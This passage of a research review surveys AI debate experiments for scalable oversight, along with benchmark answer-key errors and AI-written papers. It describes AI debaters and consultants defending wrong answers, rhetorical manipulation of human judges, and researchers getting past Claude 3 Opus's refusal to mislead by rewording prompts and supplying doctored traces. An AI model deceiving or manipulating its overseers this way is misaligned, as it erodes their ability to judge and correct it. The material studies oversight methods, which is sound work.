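This reverses the roles of expert and evaluator. Suppose a specialist who is right 65% of the time checks the answers of a model that is right 96.3% of the time on the same questions. The specialist can be right where the model is wrong on at most 3.7% of the questions, while the model must be right where the specialist is wrong on at least 31.3%. So when they disagree and one of them is right, it is the model at least 89% of the time. A specialist who overruled the model at every disagreement would make the results much worse. (The human scores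 may come from the full set of questions instead of the Diamond subset, so the real gap could be somewhat different.)

All such scores depend on the answer key, which is also written by experts who can make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' ranking stayed broadly the same afterwards, but their scores rose, which suggests that the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong.

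*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined nine widely used tests and describes three kinds of fault:

- The question is ambiguous.
- The answer key is wrong.
- The key is right, but the grading software rejects a correct answer because of its format.

Some of the wrong answer keys came from treating percentage changes as fixed amounts. For example, a car worth $10,000 that loses 10% of its value every year is worth $7,290 after three years. Subtracting $1,000 each year gives $7,000, which looks plausible enough that a reviewer who only skims the solution could easily approve it.

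To find faulty questions, the researchers used a statistical measure of how success on one question correlated with success on the others. People or models that do well on the other questions should usually do better on a sound question too. If they don't, the question should be rechecked. The researchers found faulty questions in two tests that earlier auditors had already reviewed and revised, so a second round of expert checking had also missed errors.

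*From Small to Large* (2026) used AI to audit a medical test. On 94 questions, all twelve models in the study gave answers marked wrong, and at least eight of them gave the same answer. The models may have shared a misconception, or the answer key may have been wrong. In 59 of these cases, an AI auditor doubted the key and a second reviewer, instructed to defend it, gave up. On the other 35 questions, the models' agreement wasn't enough to cast doubt on the key.

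The auditor was itself a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and could share the misconceptions of the models whose answers it judged correct. Clinicians have not yet checked its findings, so the 59 cases show only that the AI systems disagreed with the answer key. Calculating the key's error rate would require knowing which side is right in each case.

### Research written by AI

An AI system that writes research papers gives reviewers claims that may be new to everyone. A few developers have tested such systems by submitting the papers to ordinary peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only those accepted.

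In the 2021 NeurIPS figures, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If ten AI-written papers each had that chance, the probability that at least one would be accepted is 1 − 0.851¹⁰, or about 80%. Bad AI papers may well have a lower chance than the average rejected submission, which was often a borderline case. Even so, one acceptance means little unless the number of papers submitted is known.

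To get better reviewers, Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams with unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each team's research question to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out long tasks by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 worth of model use. Members of the original teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Few people could have been better qualified, since they had spent months on the same question.

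Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering but drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". It took an expert to find that step in the dense paper, but a non-expert can understand what is wrong with it once someone has pointed it out. Debate also relies on non-experts being able to recognise errors that they couldn't find themselves.

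The agents also had to decide which reviewers to believe. They sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting early versions while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the lenient one. The critical AI reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts, so they might help people find errors, but they listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how discerning the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have been right about both.

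The human reviewers weren't impartial either. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. But two research questions are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

In mathematics, software can do part of the reviewer's job. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the program doesn't need to follow the argument. This removes most of the reasoning gap, and it covers every step of the proof, while a debate covers only one line of argument.

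In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those arguments.

Even when a program has checked a formal proof, someone has to judge whether the proved statement is the one the manuscript claims. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Suppose an author writes in Lean that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes *p* and *q* for which *q* − *p* is at most 2. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 7 is 0, and every pair with the larger prime first meets the condition. Lean would correctly accept an easy proof of this statement, but the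 proof would not show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Spotting that mistake takes knowledge of both Lean and mathematics, so a formal proof can replace one kind of specialist reading with another. There is far less to read, though, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Reviewers still have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters, and the NeurIPS committees often disagreed about both.

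## Debate experiments where the judge cannot see the text

To test whether debate helps non-experts, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. Long, little-known stories are a good source of these. Two experts read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, then chooses an answer. Software checks that each quotation comes from the story, so an expert can omit or misinterpret a passage but can't invent one undetected.

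For example, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used a science-fiction story about an alien ship that has captured some people. One expert says the ship mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The other says it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters, and points out that the ship expects its masters to be displeased if the captives arrive damaged.

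### The call to test debate on people

In 2019, AI models couldn't yet debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed having people play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could study human judges without waiting for better models. They wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy. This is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win, because inexperienced debaters may be bad at lying.

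They listed several requirements for a good test. The wrong answer must be plausible, and a complete proof of the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate. The judge must also be able to check something, because if two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't, nothing they say can show her which side came up.

A good test also has to prevent human debaters from revealing that they are lying in ways an AI wouldn't. Irving and Askell tried a game in which two people argued about whether a photo showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel from each of them. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is hard for a person inventing a picture.

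They also held a few debates about theoretical computer science in which the debaters could point to short extracts from Wikipedia. In one, a layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

### Arguments that did not help

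The earliest story experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges some access to the text. Freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, argued for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, and added one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

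The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could search the whole story during that time but couldn't read it all. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes they also had the quotations, and sometimes they had the arguments as well. Accuracy varied a little with how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer:

| What the judges saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
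| Story only | 63–70% |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

The quotations helped, but adding arguments to them did not. Parrish and colleagues suggested this was because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a later survey said they had come to distrust and ignore the arguments, though they were no less accurate than the others. Lack of time was a less likely explanation. In a pilot, accuracy barely changed when the time limit varied between 60 and 120 seconds, and most workers in the main experiment answered before their time ran out.

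The two-turn experiment added rebuttals, in which new writers each attacked one of the existing arguments. The experimenters selected 16 judges for their accuracy in a pilot and gave them five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals as well. The rest of the time, they were wrong or abstained. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

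Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. They abstained much more often, but the arguments still made little difference. After the rebuttals, the judges were wrong 13.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% without any arguments.

Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and about nine in ten of the sampled rebuttals responded directly to the argument they were attacking. The researchers thought the questions were a more likely explanation. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers were defensible but the official one was better. They thought debate might still help with other material, such as highly technical questions.

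### Hiding the story completely

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate, but lost 0.05 points for every extra round.

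Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. No separate group judged unaided, but nearly all the judges began close to an even split between the two answers, so their baseline accuracy was probably around 50%. The highest achievable score was perhaps 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were doubtful or wrong.

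Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a crucial passage, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

Consultancy went worse than the difference in accuracy suggests. Under the logarithmic score, a judge who answers 50% loses 1 point. Judges lost an average of 0.89 points in debates and 1.24 in consultancies, so in a consultancy they would have done better on average by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 points of the loss, so the main problem was that judges were too confident when they were wrong.

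The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and some participants had changed by then. The difference remained statistically significant, but only barely, after they adjusted for who was judging.

Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 was the expert instead of a person. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself.

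### AI debaters and the effect of persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides for three rounds. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a copy of the model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified.

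The 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. With no help they got 60% right, but this baseline came from a different set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain is approximate. The main test used only 47 questions, but the debate result seems fairly stable, since accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across earlier trials with other questions and versions of the debaters.

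Judges were also more often right when they were more confident. They were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Shared errors would limit such a gain, so either the judges must have made fairly different mistakes or the honest debater's mistakes must have varied from one debate to another.

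Khan and colleagues also asked whether debate gets better or worse as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament between 20 versions of AI debaters and gave each a chess-style rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 76%. Each version received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers.

When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy is how often the copy arguing for the right answer wins. More persuasive debaters therefore improve accuracy only if they improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods. In the tournament, the honest side's lead grew with overall persuasiveness, and accuracy rose with it, even though persuasive arguments were selected without regard to which answer was right.

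Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As the consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and accuracy fell.

The judges in these comparisons were AI models. The only test with human judges used two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4 Turbo, which agrees with the trend, but the questions were different. Their accuracy was also very similar with the two weaker debaters, although the AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 far more persuasive, so people and AI models apparently find different things persuasive.

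These models date from 2023, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose questions that made concessions less likely, but note that debate might not work as well with a deceptive model. The student debaters are better evidence about skilled liars, since they were practised at defending positions they hadn't chosen. Still, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy none of the students found.

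### Why the later experiments succeeded

The four experiments differed in many ways at once:

| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | Crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | Selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 72% | 75% without arguments |
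| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | The same people | Quotations only | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Selected annotators | Quotations only | 88% | 78% in consultancy, 60% unaided |

Michael and colleagues suspected that their debates worked better partly because they had no fixed number of rounds, so a debater who might always have to answer another reply had less reason to lie. Their debates averaged 2.7 rounds, and a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round. But the debates with GPT-4 Turbo always ended after three rounds and worked at least as well. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, using only AI judges, and found that accuracy was highest after one or two.

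*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Judges were still more accurate with models trained to win one-turn debates than with models trained for double consultancy, although the two formats look identical to the judge when there is only one turn. Training against an opponent may therefore make arguments more useful even without rebuttals.

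**Verified quotations** can't explain the difference, because all four experiments had them. Parrish's writers selected their quotations by highlighting text in the story, and judges could click on one to see it in context. Quotations did raise the crowdworkers' accuracy by several points, though, and AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed them, because the dishonest side could lie more easily.

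Whether the judge can ask questions is the only one of these differences that anyone has tested properly on people. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from a human judge and found that judges were equally accurate either way. Questions may matter more when the topic is confusing, as it was for the layperson who misunderstood the computer science debate, than when the debate is about a story's plot, since people can usually understand a question about the plot without having read the story.

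The tournament supports debater skill as an explanation, but mainly for AI judges. In debates between people, 46% of the mistaken verdicts involved an honest debater who had missed useful evidence, which suggests that better debaters would help. But skill can't be the whole explanation. The first human trial by Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without selecting its most persuasive arguments, and judges were right in at least 86% of debates. In the earlier experiment, judges were right in only 78% of GPT-4 debates, so the prompts, questions or judges must also have made a difference.

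The remaining explanation is access to the story, which Michael and colleagues also suggested. Parrish's judges could already get about three quarters of the questions right from the story and quotations, so they had much less to gain from the arguments than judges who started at 50% or 60%. This seems the most likely explanation, but none of the four experiments tested it by running the same debates with and without access to the story.

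### Missing information or missing understanding

In the successful experiments, the judges lacked information that the debaters could supply in a form the judges could trust. Once a judge has the right passage, she may need only ordinary reading ability to choose the right answer. If so, we can learn little from these experiments about disputes in which a layperson sees all the evidence but can't understand it.

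This objection has good support. AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest side. Parrish's crowdworkers had shown the same pattern. Neither of the later experiments showed people the quotations alone, so we don't know how much the arguments contributed to the 84% and 88% accuracy. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during Khan's trials, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. When the researchers tried debate on questions with no hidden text, it didn't help a weaker AI judge.

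Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story and consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate helped because someone with the opposite interest chose half of the passages. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts' model, in which opposed parties can hide facts but not invent them. The result is a good reason to prefer debate to consultancy, but it still concerns judges who lack information.

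Even then, quotations can't settle everything. In the story about the alien ship, the honest writer's best point was that bounty hunters never appear. A judge with the full text can check this with a quick search, but no quotation can prove that something is absent. In about a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts in Khan's experiment, the right answer was hard to show with quotations. Both research teams warn that this problem could grow with larger bodies of evidence. For example, an expert's judgement may rest on thousands of cases, with no single passage that shows why it is right.

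Every debate needs some evidence that the judge can check, so including it is not in itself a design flaw. The important factor is how much the judge must know to use it. A judge needs very little knowledge to use a line of dialogue from an adventure story. The layperson in the computer science debate had equally genuine extracts from a mathematical definition but still believed the liar.

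## Debate experiments where the judge lacks knowledge or holds a belief

Showing a judge the right passage may be enough when she can't see the story, but it doesn't help a judge who can't read computer code, because she can see the whole program and still not know what it does. Researchers at New York University designed an experiment around this gap in skill, and *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains why they abandoned it.

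The judges had no programming experience. Each saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. For example, the function might drop every number that occurs more than once in a list, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. A tempting wrong answer is 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2. A programmer can find the right answer by reading a line or two of code.

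The judges then heard either a debate between two AI models or a consultancy with one. They could use a search engine, though they visited fewer than one website per session on average. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus.

According to the postmortem, the main problem was that the models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. On easy questions they couldn't defend a wrong output competently, and on harder ones the models on both sides made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused when it detected any suggestion of misleading the judge, so the researchers removed every explicit instruction to do so. They also gave the model defending the wrong output a doctored record of the program's steps leading to that output, but it still made obvious mistakes.

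Judges did well in the consultancies, which the team took as a sign that the test wasn't valid. The experiment was meant to imitate an AI system that can exploit people who know less than it does, so it needed dishonest consultants to fool the judges fairly often. The postmortem therefore doesn't treat the outcome as evidence against debate.

The pilots were also too small to compare the two methods. If judges had been right in all ten debates and only seven of ten consultancies, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Newer models could probably defend a wrong output much better, so the experiment may be worth repeating.

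### Judges with opinions about Covid-19

Judges can also go wrong because they already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single consultant, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

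| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 10% overall, by 15.2% among mainstream judges and by 4.7% among sceptics (the gaps in the last column). The 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant. Debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

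The two groups started with similar accuracy because people with correct general beliefs can still misjudge specific claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they gave up correct answers too easily. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept it in 39.5% of sessions, while sceptics kept it in 60.9%.

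The published breakdown implies that, across both groups, judges answered correctly in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would have scored about 70%, the same as with debate. Debate's 10-point advantage therefore depends on the consultant being wrong half the time.

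The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate over consultancy across the two topics.

### Can 57.6% be told from guessing?

Carro and colleagues asked whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs about less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one question, about American policy in the 1970s, the correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. People who think nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to find the false statement more plausible.

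The researchers first asked people about the general topic and balanced the groups so that about half the judges held the false general belief. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Since the judges started below 50%, a debate that merely confused them could have raised their score. If they had all forgotten their beliefs and guessed at random, average accuracy would have risen to 50%, and that rise alone would have been more than half of the improvement.

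In the main debate experiment, 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, we would expect 46 correct answers, and a result at least 7 away from that in either direction would occur about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so that accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

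Judges' changes of mind are better evidence for debate. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Random guessing doesn't explain this well. If judges had been equally likely to guess again whether they had been right or wrong, nine or ten of the 23 switches should have been away from the right answer.

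Two other experiments in the same paper used the same procedure before letting judges discuss the question with others. If we combine all three experiments and count only the answers people gave before any discussion:

- 157 of 324 people, or 48.5%, were right before the debate.
- 190, or 58.6%, were right after it.
- 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it.

With this many people, guessing would produce a score that far from 50% in only about two of every thousand experiments. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because everyone judged questions from the same ten topics. But the larger sample supports the claim that debate helps people, with a gain of about 10 points instead of 16. Final accuracy was still far below the 84% and 88% that judges reached when debaters could quote from a hidden story.

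In the main experiment, most of the improvement came from judges with the false general belief. Nine of these 45 judges were right before the debate and 20 (44%) were right afterwards, so most were still wrong. Among the 47 judges with the true general belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Of 80 judges, 41 were right before it and 39 afterwards. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while that of the debate judges rose from 58 to 68. The consultancy group happened to start with accuracy about 10 points higher, so it had less room to improve. Final accuracy was 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups of this size about a quarter of the time.

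Another experiment tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. After reading about American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy on the related question was 58.4%. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, because this is close to the 57.6% accuracy on questions that people had just read a debate about. However, the 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance either.

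The research team wrote all the statements, and no domain expert verified them. At least one of the general beliefs is debatable. The team counted it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to make human organs, and as false that nobody has yet done this. The answer depends on what counts as an organ, so a specialist might agree with some of the people the team classed as mistaken. Such errors would matter less for the accuracy figures, which come from the specific statements, but no expert verified those either.

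### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the answers people had given before any discussion as votes. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

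Weighting votes by confidence lets one confident judge outvote two hesitant ones. If two judges choose the wrong answer with confidence ratings of 40 each and the third chooses the right one with a rating of 90, the right answer wins by 90 to 80.

The weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups and the simple majority in 45, so the apparent advantage of weighting comes from two groups. The weighted vote's score is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would produce a result that far from half only about 1% of the time. But most of the improvement comes from the debate. If three independent judges each have a 58.6% chance of being right, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, which is close to the 62.5% the groups achieved by simple majority. Voting therefore adds perhaps four to seven percentage points to what the same people would score alone.

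Discussion did not make judges more accurate in an experiment where 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors did benefit from discussion when a lawyer had told them what was wrong with the flawed study, perhaps because they had a specific criticism to discuss.

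In another experiment, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, or three more correct answers among 105 people.

### AI models in place of human judges

An AI judge is much cheaper than a person, so both teams tested whether one could do the job. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas based on human participants' demographics and Covid-19 beliefs. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for an AI judge without a persona.

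Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. But a persona that scores eight points higher than real people is a poor guide to how those people would judge. The result is also hard to explain, because a description of someone's background and opinions doesn't show whether a claim about Covid-19 is true.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI judges without giving them any belief to start from:

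| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved, and Gemma, a small model with public weights, got worse. Most of the models had probably already learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. Gemma's accuracy fell from well above chance to about chance, which suggests that a weak judge can do worse after a debate between strong debaters than when answering alone.

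To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was Claude Sonnet 4. These results are weak evidence of how real beliefs change. The researchers instructed each model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the scores may partly reflect which instruction each model prioritized.

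With AI judges, larger panels were not reliably more accurate. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as three, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the theoretical argument that a jury whose members share a bias can't correct it. However, the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so we can't tell which made the difference.

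### Rhetoric and speaking order

The debaters in these experiments argued for whichever side they had, but nobody told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to do so. They used four detective stories, such as one in which a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The stories require no specialist knowledge, but the judges lacked evidence because they read only the debate, not the story itself.

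Each debate had six speeches: each side described the scene, made an accusation and then rebutted the other. The researchers first produced a plain version. They then rewrote one side's accusation, rebuttal or both to use one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring* means returning again and again to the facts in one's opening speech, so that they frame the whole case.
- *Verbosity* means using more words and supporting detail than the argument needs.
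- *Jargon* means dressing up ordinary points in legal or forensic language.
- *Fallacy* means relying on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference is the 8.6-point shift in verdicts towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

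Separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each technique. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques had an effect overall, but not which ones work.

The researchers tested each manipulated version on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but they may be more relevant to AI training, where a debater rewarded for persuading an AI judge would also learn to keep the tactics that persuade it.

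Even the debates without manipulation did not help the judges much. In these debates, 37 of 72 judges (51%) identified the culprit. The task was hard partly because the researchers had paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The debates also lacked the verified quotations that had helped people judge arguments about stories hidden from them.

Speaking order seemed to affect accuracy more than rhetoric did. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story always had the same order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference in accuracy could therefore have arisen because the second pair of stories was harder to solve.

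In the plain debates, the six AI judges did better on the second pair of stories, choosing correctly eight times out of 12, compared with five out of 12 on the first pair. That gives some support to a real order effect among people, but people and AI models may find different stories difficult. Running every story in both orders would settle whether order matters. Carro and colleagues did swap the order of their debaters' arguments.

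Few judges recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the side that seemed more biased, and 11% also identified the technique. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because 49% of people who read a debate without manipulation also reported noticing biased behaviour.

People who identified the manipulated side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of everyone else). Noticing the manipulation may not have caused this difference. The questions about bias came after the verdict, so some people may have rejected a side for other reasons and then called it biased. Those who identified the manipulated side were also no better at finding the culprit, with 52% right compared with 51% of the others.

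Attention to physical evidence looks like a more promising defence, but it may help only when a physical clue solves the case. Among people who explained their verdicts, 77% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the rest. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the necklace story, in which the guilty suspect was a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet and the other suspect was a colonel whose suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

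### Whether confident judges are right more often

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether confident judges are more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from their debate and deliberation experiments, 61% were correct. Judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for 28% of the verdicts, and 75% of those were correct. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 107 people rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of them were right.

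The two thresholds selected similar shares of the judges, 28% and 29%, so the different rating scales probably don't explain the disagreement. Since Liu's judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, their confidence seems to have been unrelated to their accuracy, rather than a sign that they were wrong.

One likely reason is that Carro's judges could draw on things they already knew. Someone who remembers reading about Concorde has good reason to be confident about the supersonic question and is more likely to get it right. Liu's judges could not have prior knowledge of a fictional necklace, so they had to base their confidence on the debate itself, and the researchers had chosen most of those debates because they were persuasive. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side, although the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.048).

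Prior knowledge can't fully explain when judges' confidence is informative. Khan and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the hidden stories, yet they were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure. A program had checked the quotations they saw, so their confidence could have come from real evidence in the story. Confidence may be informative when judges have some relevant knowledge or trustworthy evidence, and Liu's judges had little of either.

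When an experiment uses only four stories, one misleading story can produce many confident mistakes. In the story about a missing briefcase, only 29% of the people who explained their verdicts had chosen the culprit. Carro's questions covered ten topics, so one bad question had less influence on the result.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they were more than 80% sure. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is clearly worse.

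These differences affect whether confident judges should get more votes. Giving them more did no harm in Carro's groups and may have helped a little. With Liu's judges, it would have given extra weight to people who were no more accurate than the others.

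## Simulations with weaker AI models as judges

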